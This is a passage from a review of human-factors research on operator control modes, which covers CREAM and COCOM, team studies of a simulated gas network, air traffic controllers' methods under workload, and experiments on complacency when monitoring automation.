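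Time that is only temporarily inadequate is rated as making no significant difference. If a controller is overwhelmed for twenty minutes of an otherwise quiet shift, the analyst withholds the credit for adequate time but doesn't mark her down. The basic version is therefore a poor guide to short busy spells, when operators are most likely to put off their checks. The calculation also leaves out the task, so reading a gauge and diagnosing a leak get the same range under the same conditions.

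Hollnagel offered his numbers as plausible rather than definitive, and those from the basic and extended versions often disagree. In the extended version, the analyst chooses the likeliest of 13 kinds of failure for each task, takes its starting probability and multiplies it by weights for the nine conditions. Bedford and Bayley found that on average about 70% of the individual results fell inside the range from the basic version, but all 13 did so in less than 1% of combinations of conditions. This is partly because the ranges are too narrow. The starting probabilities for failures of observation differ by a factor of 70, and the conditions multiply all of them by the same amount. The opportunistic range spans only a factor of 50, so redrawing the chart could not make them all fit.

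CREAM has done better at predicting kinds of error. *Error mode prediction* (Hollnagel, Kaarstad and Lee, 1999) used it to predict which mistakes operators would make with alarm systems, and over 70% of the predictions were correct. This result doesn't test the probability ranges. In 2012 Hollnagel added a disclaimer to *CREAM*, a web page about the method, calling the method obsolete because it deals with how actions fail rather than how performance varies, covers only the human part of a system, and lends support to the concept of "error". He did not give up the wider approach that includes the control modes, and Woltjer and colleagues cite him describing it in 2022 as still relevant.

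### Balancing the gas network

CREAM requires only that the modes differ in reliability. COCOM also implies that people move through the modes in order, without skipping any. Stanton and colleagues tested this in 2001 and considered their study the first independent test of COCOM.

Ninety-six people, three-quarters of them students, formed 24 teams of four. After an hour of training, each team ran a simulated gas network for about an hour. The network supplied four areas, and each team member was in charge of one. Gas entered an area at a constant rate through a regulator, but customers drew it unevenly, and team members learned of a change in demand only after it had happened. To cover a shortfall, they could use gas stored in the pipes, empty a storage tank called a holder, or open the regulator further. They had to keep the pressure between 10 and 38 bar, preferably near 10, and end the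 day with as much gas as they had at the start.

Changing the total flow to the four areas carried heavy financial penalties. If North needed more gas and South needed less, the cheapest solution was to adjust both areas' regulators together, leaving the total unchanged. A person who watched only their own area could keep it within limits but would miss chances to offset one area's change with another's.

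Half of the teams worked in one place, and the other half worked apart, linked by telephone and video. Within each half, six teams had a "virtual" display, a three-dimensional picture of the valves, pipes and holder. The other six had an "abstract" display, a red hexagon that changed shape with the network's predicted state at the end of the day. A regular green hexagon showed the ideal state.

One researcher coded each minute of the recordings as one of the four control modes. The table shows how often teams moved between each pair of modes, either down towards scrambled control or up towards strategic control.

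| Pair of modes | Moves down | Moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic (skipping tactical) | 2 | 0 |
| Tactical and scrambled (skipping opportunistic) | 3 | 0 |
| Strategic and scrambled (skipping both) | 0 | 0 |

The teams changed mode 280 times, or about once every five minutes per team. Only five of these changes skipped a mode, and Stanton and colleagues concluded that teams move through the modes in the order Hollnagel predicted. They also note that the model allows for some direct moves between tactical and scrambled control. On that reading, three of the five skips fit the model and only two were exceptions.

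Teams skipped modes much less often than chance would predict. Most moves were into or out of the two middle modes, which limited the number of possible skips, but this explains only part of the result. If a team leaving one mode had entered the others in proportion to how often teams entered them overall, about 60 of the 280 moves would have skipped a mode. The evidence is thinner for strategic control, where only 24 moves began or ended, and two of the 19 moves out of it were skips.

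The researchers stress that teams often recovered, and that there was no gradual deterioration over the hour. The first point is right, since 127 moves were upward. But 153 were downward, and teams left strategic control 19 times and returned to it only five times. A team that left strategic control more often than it returned must have started there, so at least 14 teams began in strategic control and finished in another mode. This count might be off, because the table leaves out minutes in which nobody interacted. Teams could also have produced this pattern without losing control, because people often plan at the start of a task and then carry out the plan.

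### How much the coding can support

A single rater coded the minutes in sequence on an ordered scale, and this alone could produce many of the one-step moves. If a team started to flounder just after a minute coded as tactical, the rater would naturally choose the next mode down, opportunistic, even if the team had dropped straight to scrambled control. A minute that began in tactical control and ended in scrambled control would also look opportunistic on the whole. In both cases, the record would show a gradual decline where the team had skipped a mode. Researchers could check this by cutting the recordings into one-minute clips and giving them in random order to raters who don't know that the modes form a scale.

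To check reliability, a second trained researcher coded three of the 24 tapes, chosen at random. The two sets of codes had a Spearman correlation of 0.793, which Stanton and colleagues took as grounds for high confidence in the categories. However, this statistic measures how similarly two raters rank the minutes, not how often they choose the same mode. If the first rater codes four minutes as strategic, tactical, opportunistic and tactical, and the second codes them as tactical, opportunistic, scrambled and opportunistic, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though they disagree about every minute.

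The correlation shows that both researchers saw broadly the same rises and falls in control, but the test depends on moves between named modes. If the researchers differ by one mode for a single minute, one record can contain two moves that the other lacks. The percentage of minutes with identical codes would have been more informative, as would Cohen's kappa, which corrects that percentage for agreement by chance.

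A larger limitation is that the experiment didn't vary workload. Every team had the same task, and the conditions differed only in where people sat and what they saw. Demand for gas changed during the session, but the researchers didn't compare those changes with the moves between modes. They also didn't count how often people checked their displays. The table is therefore evidence about the order of the modes, though the way the rater assigned them weakens it. It doesn't show that higher workload moves people down that order, or that people monitor less in the lower modes.

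### Together and apart

Whether team members worked together or apart made more difference to their control modes than which display they used. Teams in one place, whichever display they had, spent more time in tactical control than separated teams with the abstract display. They also spent less time in scrambled control than separated teams with the virtual display. Among separated teams, those with the abstract display spent more time in opportunistic control than those with the virtual display. The display made no significant difference among teams in one place, and no two conditions differed significantly in strategic control.

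Each comparison involved only six teams against six, but some groups barely overlapped. In one comparison, the researchers measured time in tactical control for teams whose members were together and used the virtual display, and for teams whose members were apart and used the abstract one. Across the 36 possible pairs of one team from each group, the result was equivalent to 35 pairs in the expected direction and one tie.

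Stanton and colleagues describe how the teams that worked apart became reactive. In some sessions nobody spoke for the first several minutes, and people then made decisions on their own. With the abstract display, they might notice after a step or two that the hexagon was badly out of shape, and react to that. This display had less to search through, which should have left more time to plan, but there was little sign that the remote teams used the time that way. If this account is right, they fell into opportunistic control because they coordinated poorly rather than because they were overloaded, and giving them less work would not have helped much.

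The recordings may exaggerate the difference, though, because people who sit together plan aloud, and someone alone at a screen may plan just as carefully in silence. The rater could also see which teams were sitting together. The researchers mention that the best-performing team worked together with the abstract display and planned constantly, but one team isn't enough to show that higher modes gave better results. The researchers assumed that tactical control was preferable to scrambled control.

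An earlier field study by Stanton and Ashleigh (2000) looked at real control rooms in the energy distribution industry. They sorted what the teams did into planning, maintaining awareness of the system, sharing knowledge, responding to the system in real time, and everything else, but did not code control modes. They compared teams by season, by how long members had worked together and by how the teams were organised, without varying load.

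According to Stanton and colleagues' summary, teams did more planning and awareness work in winter than in summer. Awareness work is close to monitoring, so if winter was the busier season, as one would expect for an energy network in a cold climate, people monitored more when they had more to do. COCOM implies the reverse for people short of time. The teams may have been responding sensibly to a network with less slack, the winter load may have stayed well within what they could handle, or the winter teams may have differed in other ways.

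Teams with a hierarchy spent more time responding to the system than teams whose members shared authority. Stanton and colleagues suggest that shared authority may improve performance. They base this on Hollnagel's view that strategic control is better, not on a comparison of how well the control rooms performed.

### Other ways to identify the mode

Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012) at Lund University tried to make the rater's judgement more explicit. In *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, they tested a scoring protocol on 22 Swedish fire officers in two groups of eleven. Each group acted as a command staff twice, first for a plane crash and then for a road accident with hazardous goods. For every five minutes of video, an evaluator noted how much information the team sought, whether it compared alternatives, whether it followed a procedure, and whether interruptions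 such as telephone calls disrupted its plans. The team also answered a questionnaire about things that are hard to see, such as its goals and whether it had enough time. Each answer counted towards one or more modes, and the team was assigned the mode with the highest total score.

In one interval of the plane crash, opportunistic control scored highest, with 0.92 points. In the next five minutes, scrambled control scored highest with 0.56, against 0.45 for tactical and 0.42 for opportunistic. The questionnaire answers were the same for both intervals, because the team had answered once for a longer period. The mode changed because the team stopped seeking information while it had trouble passing on what it already knew. Seeking little information therefore contributes to a low mode rating in this protocol, so a researcher can't use the protocol to show that people in low modes seek less.

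The instructors wanted the officers to feel stressed, so they sent stressful news more often to teams that were coping well. Load therefore both affected a team's control and depended on it, which makes the results hard to interpret. During the plane crash, one group hovered around opportunistic control and fell into scrambled control three times, while the other stayed in tactical control throughout. The instructors thought the second group generally performed better, so it probably stayed in the higher mode under more pressure.

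The first group may also have scored low because theirs was the only session in which the officers got the questionnaire in English, which they had difficulty understanding. Lindbom and colleagues had no second evaluator to check the scores, and they call for such a check before anyone uses the protocol in earnest. They also report one drop straight from tactical to scrambled control, which Stanton and colleagues had seen only three times in 24 sessions. The team may have passed through opportunistic control too briefly for it to show up in scores given for five-minute intervals.

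Of these studies, only the airline rescheduling experiment by Feigh and colleagues deliberately varied the pressure, by setting different time limits. The students rated their own control mode on a scale from scrambled to strategic, so the order of the modes was built into this measure too. The bomb threat in the final run raised their ratings for mental demand, time pressure and frustration, but it did not generally lower their control. This run always came last, so practice may have offset some of the pressure.

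Students who said they were in scrambled control found worse solutions than those in opportunistic control (p = 0.033), but there was no significant difference across the four modes as a whole. CREAM's ranges suggest that work should improve at each step up the scale. The researchers also wanted a computer to be able to detect the control mode while people worked, but the average time between mouse clicks didn't predict it.

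In the Boeing 747 simulator, two raters gave each crew a mode for each phase of the flight. All crews faced the same scripted events, so Woltjer and colleagues did not vary load. Their ratings raise a difficulty for minute-by-minute coding in the gas-network study, because a crew could be in different modes on two tasks at once. Crews handled the damaged engines and planned the second approach largely at the same time, but the raters scored the two tasks separately. One crew was opportunistic with the engines but tactical, and later strategic, with the approach. Two of the other eight crews also had noticeably more control over the approach than over the engines.

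A rater who must give a crew one mode per minute has to ignore one of these tasks or average them. The problem is worse in a gas team, where four people each run an area and one may be planning the evening's supply while another tries switches at random. Averaging the two would give opportunistic control, which describes neither person. Some of the steady one-step mode changes coded for the gas teams could have come from such averaging, as individuals changed mode one after another.

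Woltjer and colleagues classified the activities of their Airbus A330 crews by ECOM layer but did not rate the crews' control modes. The crews again faced the same scripted failures, but the researchers recorded from 28 to 200 activities per crew. The crew with 200 tried twice to land at Amsterdam before going to Brussels. Crews can thus create much of their own taskload through earlier decisions, and a busy crew in a low control mode may be busy because it had already lost control. To find out whether load changes the mode, researchers have to set the load themselves, as they did in a 2026 experiment that varied task demand.

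## Air traffic controllers who change method as traffic grows

Air traffic controllers tell pilots what heading, altitude and speed to fly, watch the result on radar and step in when two aircraft may come too close. The work resembles supervisory control, though controllers supervise pilots rather than machines. The number of aircraft in a controller's charge is a convenient measure of taskload. In the early 1970s, the French ergonomist Jean-Claude Sperandio studied what controllers do differently as that number rises.

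According to *Problems in the Assessment of Mental Load* (Bainbridge, 1974), approach controllers with four aircraft used direct routing, working out the shortest path to the runway for each one. With eight aircraft, they used standard routing, sending them to a stacking point, where aircraft can wait their turn, and then along the same approach. The two methods were equally safe. Standard routing involved more talking, but it was more routine, and the controller needed to know less about each aircraft. As traffic grew, controllers also used simpler messages with less repetition and divided the work differently within the team.

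Mogford, Guttman and colleagues (1995) report in *The Complexity Construct in Air Traffic Control* that Sperandio's controllers considered each aircraft's performance, geographical position and flight level (its assigned height) in light traffic, but looked only at the most critical data, such as flight levels, in heavy traffic.

Flight level is a sensible thing to keep checking, because two aircraft can't collide while they stay at different levels. In a 1965 study that Bainbridge describes, some controllers sorted the paper strips for their aircraft by flight level and others by area. Sorting by level was faster, and there was evidence that the controllers who did it foresaw conflicts earlier. A controller who checks fewer things about each aircraft may therefore notice just as many of the conflicts that matter.

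### Why eight aircraft need not be twice the work

If every aircraft flies its own route, any two of them might conflict. Four aircraft make 6 pairs and eight make 28, so a controller who keeps using direct routes as traffic doubles from four to eight could have more than four times as many comparisons to make. If the controller instead has all eight follow one another along a single approach, there are only 7 gaps between neighbours to watch, one more than the 6 comparisons for four aircraft on direct routes.

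Büsing and Hansman (2005), in *Air Traffic Control Operating Modes and the Management of Complexity*, describe several features of the airspace that save controllers effort in this way. Standard flows let a controller use an aircraft's stream to predict where it will go. Where two streams merge, the controller can concentrate on the merging point and compare when aircraft will reach it. The controller can also manage aircraft in level flight at different heights as separate groups.

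The savings disappear for aircraft that don't fit the stream. If eight aircraft follow one another, the controller has 7 gaps to watch. If seven follow one another and the eighth crosses their path while climbing, the controller has 6 gaps to watch and must also compare the eighth aircraft with each of the other seven, which makes 13 comparisons. The number of aircraft is therefore only a rough measure of what the situation demands.

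Büsing and Hansman suggest that controllers regulate complexity by switching between operating modes, which are different ways of using these features and are distinct from Hollnagel's control modes. They gave participants a simplified traffic-control task with varying amounts of traffic, and the participants appeared to use all the predicted modes.

People may also use more uniform methods because they have fewer options. Mogford and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Coeterier in which controllers put four to seven arriving aircraft in order for each of two simulated runways. Three military airfields restricted the airspace around one of the runways. Methods became more uniform at both runways as traffic increased, but they were more uniform at the restricted runway at every traffic level. Restricted airspace had the same effect as extra traffic, so a controller who uses uniform methods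 isn't necessarily short of mental capacity.

Coeterier's results also complicate the expectation, drawn from COCOM, that people plan most when they have the most time. With many aircraft or little room, few solutions were available, and controllers had to plan earlier to avoid conflicts. With few aircraft and plenty of room, they could improvise. Spare time makes planning possible, but controllers in light traffic may have no reason to plan far ahead.

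### A loop that steadies the load

Sperandio (1978), in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, proposed that for a given task and controller, some procedures create less load than others. As demand rises, controllers relax some of the quality standards they had set for themselves and use the less demanding procedures more, which reduces their load.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each aircraft takes 10 seconds of a controller's attention per minute on a direct route and 5 on the standard route. The controller can then handle at most six aircraft on direct routes, or twelve on the standard route. Eight aircraft would need 80 seconds per minute on direct routes, but on the standard route they need only 40, the same as four on direct routes. On a graph, mental work rises with traffic, drops when the controller changes method, and rises again. Bainbridge, who reproduces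 Sperandio's version of this graph, notes that controllers mix the methods in practice, so the drops are less abrupt.

In this example, a researcher who compared workload at four and eight aircraft would find no difference and might conclude that traffic had no effect. Sperandio suggested using the changes in procedure as an indirect sign of load.

Sperandio's loop dampens a disturbance, whereas the one Stanton and colleagues described for people in scrambled control amplifies it. A controller can keep the load steady by switching to a less demanding method, as long as one exists that still keeps aircraft safely apart. Once the controller is using the least demanding acceptable method, the next few aircraft add to the load in full.

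The change of method can reasonably be called regulation rather than collapse, because controllers kept their main objective, safety, gave up secondary ones, and changed before they were overloaded. Bainbridge reports that experienced controllers changed earlier than inexperienced ones. In the example, a controller who changes at five aircraft still has 10 seconds a minute to reorganise the traffic, while one who waits for the sixth has none. Standard routing is tactical control in Hollnagel's terms because it follows a set procedure, but a controller who adopts it in good time is also planning ahead, which an observer who saw only the routine might miss.

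When controllers change method, aircraft that might have flown straight to the runway take a longer route. Bainbridge points out that controllers have so many methods to choose from because safety is the chief criterion, and any method that meets it is acceptable. If their employer judged them on fuel or punctuality as strictly as on safety, the same change could count as a failure.

Researchers in the 1970s knew little about how performance finally breaks down. A 1943 study of fatigue by Frederic Bartlett had found that the organisation of the work failed first. People still carried out each operation adequately, but in the wrong order or at the wrong time. Other early studies found that people concentrated on a few aspects of the task, or checked the same values more often than they needed to. Bainbridge records that the usual assumption was different: people would first go too far in saving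 time and effort, working so fast that they made too many mistakes or shortening messages until nobody understood them.

The number of checks a controller makes is hard to interpret as a measure of monitoring. Controllers may check less because they have adopted a method that takes less effort or because they have stopped monitoring properly, and a controller who is losing track of the traffic may check more. Bainbridge cautions that overload may not disrupt performance in the same way as fatigue.

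### Spending effort or lowering the goal

The psychologist Robert Hockey later proposed a more general theory than Sperandio's account of what controllers do when demand rises. Hockey's compensatory control model also covers people who stay with a demanding method. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, a 2022 review, outlines the model's two levels of control. At the lower level, people do well-learned tasks automatically and with little effort. A process Hockey called the effort monitor detects when the demands exceed what they can handle this way, and they then switch to a higher level of deliberate control.

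In Hockey's theory, they then have two main options. They can put in more effort, which protects their performance on the main task for a while, but long or intense strain can use up that effort until performance falls anyway. Or they can save effort by lowering the goal and accepting work that is slower, less accurate or less complete. A controller with six aircraft could concentrate harder to keep giving each one the shortest route, and be exhausted an hour later. Or she could decide that the shortest route no longer matters. Sperandio's controllers lowered secondary goals like this one and kept the main one.

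People who choose to work harder may still perform worse in ways that go unnoticed. Hockey called these losses latent decrements. Attention narrows, so peripheral tasks suffer, and people rely on rules of thumb for work outside the main task. Monitoring can suffer in this way whenever it is peripheral. If an operator's main task is to keep production going and the automation rarely fails, she can neglect her checks for weeks without affecting the production figures. The loss becomes apparent only when something goes wrong that a check would have caught.

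Controllers can also reduce the demand itself. According to the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a controller may stop doing less important tasks, ask a colleague to take one over, increase the spacing between aircraft, or keep aircraft out of the sector. Keeping aircraft out lowers the taskload, but the neighbouring controller then has to hold them. Standard routing, by contrast, lowers the workload without changing the number of aircraft.

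Researchers disagree about why people adapt. A 1993 model by Rouse and colleagues implies that people keep their workload within acceptable limits, even if they perform less well. The National Research Council argues that this explanation is incomplete, because people, including Sperandio's controllers, may also adapt to keep their performance acceptable. The two motives could lead people to drop different checks. Someone who mainly wants to limit workload would drop the most tiring ones, while someone protecting performance would drop those that matter least to the results they are judged on, even if those checks are easy.

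### Planning with too little to spare

Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich of Iowa State University connected this line of research to Hollnagel's model in *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026). They asked 37 participants to play an air traffic control game in three sessions and at four levels of task demand. Participants had practised more by the third session, so the researchers could compare sessions to see the effect of experience. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their control mode and the mental resources they felt they had available. The questions described specific behaviour, which should make the answers easier to compare than ratings on a scale labelled only with the names of the modes. The researchers measured performance from the game's records.

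Participants felt they had fewer resources when the task was more demanding, and more when they had more experience. They planned more, using modes closer to the strategic end, when they had more resources or experience. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it supports the order of events in COCOM but doesn't show how much a given increase in demand reduces planning.

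Kim and colleagues also report that perceived resources mediated the effect of demand on control mode. In other words, demand reduced planning at least partly because it left people feeling that they had less to spare. Suppose that moving from the easiest to the hardest level lowers perceived resources by 2 points. Suppose also that, among games at the same level, each point of resources goes with half a point more planning. The path through perceived resources then accounts for a loss of 2 × 0.5 = 1 point of planning. If planning falls by 1.2 points in total, the other 0.2 must come from something else, such as harder levels offering fewer chances to plan. (The numbers are again invented.)

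This supports the claim that load changes the control mode more directly than the earlier studies do. The gas-network experiment didn't vary load. The airline rescheduling experiment varied the time limit and then introduced a sudden change in the task, whereas Kim and colleagues set four levels of demand. They could also compare the same people under different demands, so the results don't just reflect a difference between habitual planners and everyone else.

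The evidence for the middle step is weaker than for the first. The researchers set the demand, but they only measured perceived resources and control mode, both by questionnaire. A participant frustrated by a game might have given low answers to both. Planning might also make people feel they have more resources, rather than the reverse. A player who puts aircraft in a tidy stream early may feel less stretched later, much as some of the Boeing 747 crews created time for themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the resources people think they have while keeping the traffic the same, for instance by telling half of them that a colleague is ready to help.

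In the experiment, planful control was associated with better performance when participants felt they had plenty of resources and the task was complex. Performance declined when they chose planful modes despite feeling short of resources. Kim and colleagues conclude that people should match their control mode to their resources, and that training could teach them to judge both.

This supports the suspicion of Feigh and colleagues that a less planned mode is sometimes the better choice. But the advice depends on how the two modes compare when resources are short. If planners score 90 when they have resources to spare and 60 when they don't, planning has become less effective, but it may still be the better choice. Players short of resources should stop planning if those who react to events score 70 under the same conditions, but not if they score 50. The researchers' conclusion implies that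 reacting scores higher when resources are short, because otherwise matching the mode to the resources would not help.

Cause and effect are uncertain here as well. Participants chose their own modes, and someone whose game is going badly may feel short of resources as a result. A stronger test would tell some participants to plan ahead and others to deal with aircraft as they came. The consequences of failure are also mild in a game, so participants can try an ambitious plan, fail and start again, whereas a working controller has a strong reason to switch to a simpler method before the plan fails.

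Kim and colleagues studied decisions rather than the monitoring of automation, so any lesson for monitoring is indirect. An operator who tries to make every anticipatory check with too little time may, like Johnson's simulated strategic pilot, plan more checks than they can carry out. Checking a short, fixed set of the most important values could be safer, because the operator would at least decide in advance what to leave out. Controllers who looked only at flight levels did something like this. Choosing which values to check still leaves open how often to check each one.

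### Where the cheaper methods run out

Working controllers postpone tasks when they are busy. Soede, Coeterier and Stassen timed an approach controller's handling of 134 flights for a 1971 field study, which Mogford and colleagues summarise. The more the controller was communicating with aircraft, the longer it took to transfer an aircraft to the control tower's radio frequency, because the transfer waited while other conversations went on. Any harm from the delay would depend on how close the aircraft was to landing.

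Grossberg's study of the Chicago control centre gives a better idea of when controllers lose control. For 21 months in 1987 and 1988, he collected data on operational errors, in which controllers let aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. He also asked 97 controllers what made their sectors difficult and combined the four highest-rated factors into an index. The index correlated strongly with the number of errors in each sector (0.74). The US Federal Aviation Administration's standard formula, which adds up weighted counts of flights and coordination, correlated less strongly (0.44).

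The factors that the Chicago controllers mentioned most often included merging and spacing aircraft, climbing and descending aircraft, and a mixture of aircraft types. Büsing and Hansman say that climbing aircraft and aircraft with very different speeds don't fit the simplifications. One possible explanation for Grossberg's result is therefore that errors accumulate where controllers can't use a less demanding method. But sectors differ in many ways, and controllers also named heavy traffic and frequent coordination, which could cause errors directly.

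Light traffic doesn't guarantee safety either. The National Research Council cites studies of errors under low to moderate traffic complexity. Regulation can protect a controller from overload, but it doesn't ensure that they use their spare capacity to watch more closely.

A new tool gives controllers another method to choose from, but they may abandon it just when designers expect it to be most useful. *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently*, by Kraut, Mercer and colleagues, compared two retired controllers who managed identical simulated traffic bound for Atlanta. Both had to deliver each aircraft to a fixed point within 25 seconds of its scheduled time. With a planning tool, they could draw a new route on the screen and see when the aircraft would arrive and whether the route conflicted with another aircraft. They could also tell the pilot to turn without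 using the tool.

The controller known as Alpha preferred the tool, while the one known as Zulu relied more on familiar methods. In the most demanding of the 17 runs examined, both gave more headings, which are instructions that take an aircraft off its planned route. Alpha's aircraft left their routes 5 times in that run, compared with about once per run across all runs. Zulu's left theirs 15 times, compared with between four and five times per run overall. Kraut and colleagues conclude that even Alpha fell back on manual control because it was quicker.

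Giving a heading takes little effort, but it leaves work for later. An aircraft on a planned route turns at the next waypoint, whereas an aircraft on a heading keeps going until the controller turns it back, so the controller has to watch it and remember to act. Headings therefore reduce workload less reliably than Sperandio's standard routing, which reduced what the controller had to keep track of. If a busy controller gives too many headings, the postponed work could overload them soon afterwards.

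Alpha seems to have found the demanding run harder than Zulu did. On a seven-point scale, Alpha's workload rating for that run was 2.2 points above the average for the other runs, compared with 0.4 for Zulu. Alpha's aircraft also came fairly close to one another four times, and Zulu's did so twice. Two people are too few to show that the tool was to blame, and the researchers chose this pair because they worked differently. Alpha had about a week's experience with the tool and a career's experience without it, so the tool might have become the quicker method with more practice.

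The workload ratings in this simulation can't establish whether high workload makes people reactive, because the scale included reactive work in its descriptions of high workload. Every three minutes, the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6. The description of level 5 included working reactively and relying heavily on automation, and level 6 included "reactive and scramble mode". A controller who was very busy but still planning ahead had no accurate rating to choose. The scale's link between high workload and reliance on automation is also doubtful, since Alpha used the planning tool less when the traffic was hardest.

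If automation gave the instructions, controllers would be spared that work but would still have to watch the result. In a 1971 study by Krol, described by Mogford and colleagues, controllers tended to report less workload when they controlled an aircraft on radar than when they only monitored one. Krol's explanation was that a controller who has just given an instruction can predict where the aircraft will be for many seconds, while one who is only watching is less certain what the pilot will do.

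## Laboratory operators who watch automation while doing other tasks

To count the automation failures that operators miss, psychologists need to control when the failures happen. Many have used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a desktop flight simulation that NASA's Langley Research Center produced around 1990. It doesn't copy any particular aircraft, so students can take part as well as pilots.

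The basic version has three tasks in separate windows on one screen. In the tracking task, participants use a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of its window. In the fuel task, they switch pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level, and occasionally a pump stops for a minute. In the gauge task, four pointers for temperature and pressure fluctuate around the middle of their scales, and participants press a key when one goes out of range. Researchers can automate any of these tasks and make the automation fail when they choose.

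### Failures without a warning light

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments. In the first, participants did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while a program managed the gauges. In the second, participants only monitored the gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 participants.

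Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the program detected a fault, a red light came on and the program corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault corrected itself. The red light therefore signalled only faults that the program was already correcting, so a participant who monitored reactively, waiting for a light, would have missed every fault that the program failed to detect.

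The groups differed in how reliable the program was and whether its reliability changed.

| Group | Faults the program caught per block | Faults left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The researchers expected constant reliability to make people complacent. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens if the device always behaves the same way. They therefore expected people to stay more open-minded about how good a program was if its reliability kept changing.

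Participants worked through twelve blocks in four sessions. The constant and variable groups differed significantly in every block except the first. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80% of the program's failures, while detection in the constant group stayed low. In the last two blocks, the program stopped catching faults altogether. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group.

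Participants who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability varied. So people could see the failures perfectly well, at least in half-hour sessions. (Over long quiet periods, people miss failures for other reasons.)

The two constant subgroups did not differ significantly, which surprised the researchers. One would expect people to watch a program more closely if it misses seven faults in sixteen than if it misses two. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. If the researchers divided the 24 people evenly, each constant subgroup had six members, and with only two missed faults to catch per block, a participant in the high-reliability subgroup could only score 0%, 50% or 100%. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes at least one other experiment in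 which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

While the program works, poor monitoring only slightly reduces the number of faults caught. Suppose one participant catches 80% of the faults left to them and another catches 20%. With the high-reliability program, the first participant and the program together catch 15.6 faults per block, and the second participant and the program catch 14.4. When the program stops altogether, the first participant catches 12.8 and the second catches 3.2.

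The experiments compare monitoring gauges alone with monitoring them alongside two other tasks, so they show that other work affects detection but not how detection changes as that work increases. The researchers also told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the program would handle the gauges, though they added that it was not completely reliable and needed supervision. Participants who neglected the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. The researchers had influenced which task would be dropped first, as with Johnson's simulated pilot, whose checks ranked below most other work.

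### Attention drawn to competing tasks

NASA's incident-reporting system once defined complacency as a kind of self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) instead defines it by where operators direct their attention. In their account, an operator with manual tasks and an automated task tends to favour the manual ones, and this shift of attention is complacency whether or not the operator feels self-satisfied.

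The account fits the contrast between the two 1993 experiments, since participants with only gauges to watch had nothing else to attend to. Merritt and colleagues review several eye-tracking studies that also support it, in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. When other researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, people still missed failures, so the distance the eyes had to travel was evidently not the main problem.

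If tracking takes attention away from the gauges, people should monitor the gauges better when they don't have to track. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 1992 in a separate experiment, in which participants watched the gauges without automated help. When a program took over either tracking or fuel management, participants responded to faults faster (p < 0.05) and seemed to detect more of them (p < 0.06). The benefit faded over four rounds, perhaps because tracking took less attention with practice, so participants gained less from handing it over.

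Parasuraman and Manzey are less hopeful about practice, reporting that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. This is compatible with the more hopeful finding, because practice can make a manual task easier without making anyone look more often at a program that seems to be working.

Competition for attention can't be the whole explanation, because the constant and variable groups had the same manual tasks but caught different numbers of failures. People must also adjust to how the automation behaves, and that adjustment may be quite simple. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model in which networks of simple units represent mental processes. The model reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the effect of varying reliability.

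None of the MATB experiments described here identified participants' control modes, and two of Hollnagel's modes could explain the neglect of the gauges. It looks like opportunistic control, because the constantly drifting circle in the tracking task is more salient than a pointer under a green light. But participants who decided at the start to give tracking most of their attention and glanced at the gauges at regular intervals would be in tactical control, and they might miss just as many failures.

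### Whether missed failures prove complacency

Ten years before Parasuraman and Manzey's review, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. To call behaviour complacent, they wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Even an operator who divides their time perfectly among several things will be looking elsewhere when some failures occur. Moray and Inagaki argued that to show complacency, researchers must work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often than that.

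Merritt and colleagues argue that if researchers infer complacency only when someone misses a failure, they can't use complacency to explain the miss. By that definition, an operator who never checks the automation would count as conscientious as long as nothing went wrong. Definitions that also require the operator to have checked less than some standard leave open where that standard comes from.

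A simple calculation shows how one could set it. Suppose that each look at the automation costs c, because the operator has to neglect something else to take it. Failures occur at random, at a rate of r per minute, and each does harm of h per minute until the operator looks. If the operator looks every T minutes, a failure goes unseen for T/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is

c/T + rhT/2

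The first part falls as looks become rarer and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

best T = √(2c/(rh))

In an invented case, the automation fails once every 100 minutes (r = 0.01) and a failure does 50 units of harm per minute. If each look at the automation does 1 unit of harm to the operator's other work, the best interval between looks is √(2/0.5) = 2 minutes. If that work becomes more demanding, so that each look does 4 units of harm, the best interval rises to √(8/0.5) = 4 minutes.

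| Minutes between looks | Cost per minute when a look costs 1 | Cost per minute when a look costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 2.50 |
| 16 | 4.06 | 4.25 |

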